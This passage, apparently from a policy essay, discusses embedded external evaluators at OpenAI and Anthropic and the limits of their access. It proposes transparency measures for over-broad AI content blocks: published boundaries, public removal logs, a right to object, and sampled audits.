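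Anthropic also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying for this work, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four evaluators: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests, which Transluce says is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

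If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. However, the committee belongs to the company's own foundation and isn't a court. OpenAI can ask for redactions of any non-public information, a much wider category than Anthropic's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. In a removal dispute, the key witness might be an engineer who remembers where a deleted dataset had been copied. Such a rule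 would keep her account out of the report until the developer confirmed it or the evaluators found the copy.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and that one proposal was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work.

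Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that these evaluations cover removal claims. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. METR's work at Anthropic covers risks, incidents and safety practices. An evaluator might test a filter for dangerous biology, but the published terms don't provide for checking whether a company deleted a novelist's book. No outsider, including the novelist, can request such a check.

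### When both sides agree on too wide a boundary

All these procedures assume that somebody complains. If a studio asks an image company to block every masked hero on a rooftop and the company agrees, neither has reason to complain. An illustrator with her own masked hero and a student writing a parody both lose out, but they had no part in the agreement.

Outside groups can sometimes speak for them. In the Concord case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI lawsuits, lists several music industry groups behind a brief for the publishers. But such groups aren't parties, so they can't appeal, and they usually hear of a private agreement only after the two sides have signed it, if at all.

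European copyright law offers better examples to follow. In *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014), film companies wanted an Austrian internet provider to block a pirate site. The EU's Court of Justice allowed an order that left the method to the provider, as long as the block didn't needlessly cut users off from lawful material. It also held that users must be able to assert their rights in court once they know what the provider has done. Germany's 2021 law on upload platforms goes further. If a platform repeatedly blocks lawful uploads by mistake, a non-profit association that represents users can sue to make it stop.

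The German rule would suit AI models well. Few people would sue over one refused picture, but an association could collect hundreds of examples. To do that, it would need to know about the blocks. The *Santa Clara Principles*, which civil society groups first published in 2018, are meant to make such information available for social networks. The groups want companies to publish how much they remove, tell affected users why, and let them appeal. For AI models, this would mean published boundaries, a public log of requests and a right to object.

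A published boundary is a short statement of what the company blocks and why, such as "this named character, in any pose, but not other masked heroes". For requests from large rights holders, the company could publish a draft and take comments for a few weeks before the filter goes live. Publishing a draft for comment would be wrong for requests to remove an intimate image, because the person needs speed and privacy, and for requests to remove details that would help someone make a weapon.

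Two public logs exist for other services. Lumen, an archive based at Harvard, collects copies of removal notices from Google and other companies, and the best-known estimate of faulty copyright notices used a sample from it. The Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to send the reasons for their removals to a public database, without personal data. A log for AI companies could record the kind of requester, the legal ground, the wording of the boundary, and whether the company changed the training data, the weights or a filter. Requests from private people should appear only as totals, because an entry such as "a dentist in Kiel, fraud" would reveal almost everything the dentist wanted hidden.

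Under a right to object, the refusal would include the rule that blocked the user's picture and a way to request a human review, rather than just a vague apology. An outside body would settle any remaining disputes. Most users would just try another prompt, so a low number of objections would be weak evidence that the boundary was right.

An auditor would therefore have to look at the blocked outputs directly. If a rule had blocked 10,000 pictures and 60 in a random sample of 200 lay outside the published boundary, then probably between 24% and 36% of all the blocked pictures did. The company would have to keep blocked outputs long enough to be sampled, which means storing some of the material that a requester wanted gone, along with other users' prompts. A short storage period and a small sample would reduce the risk of keeping this material, but wouldn't remove it.
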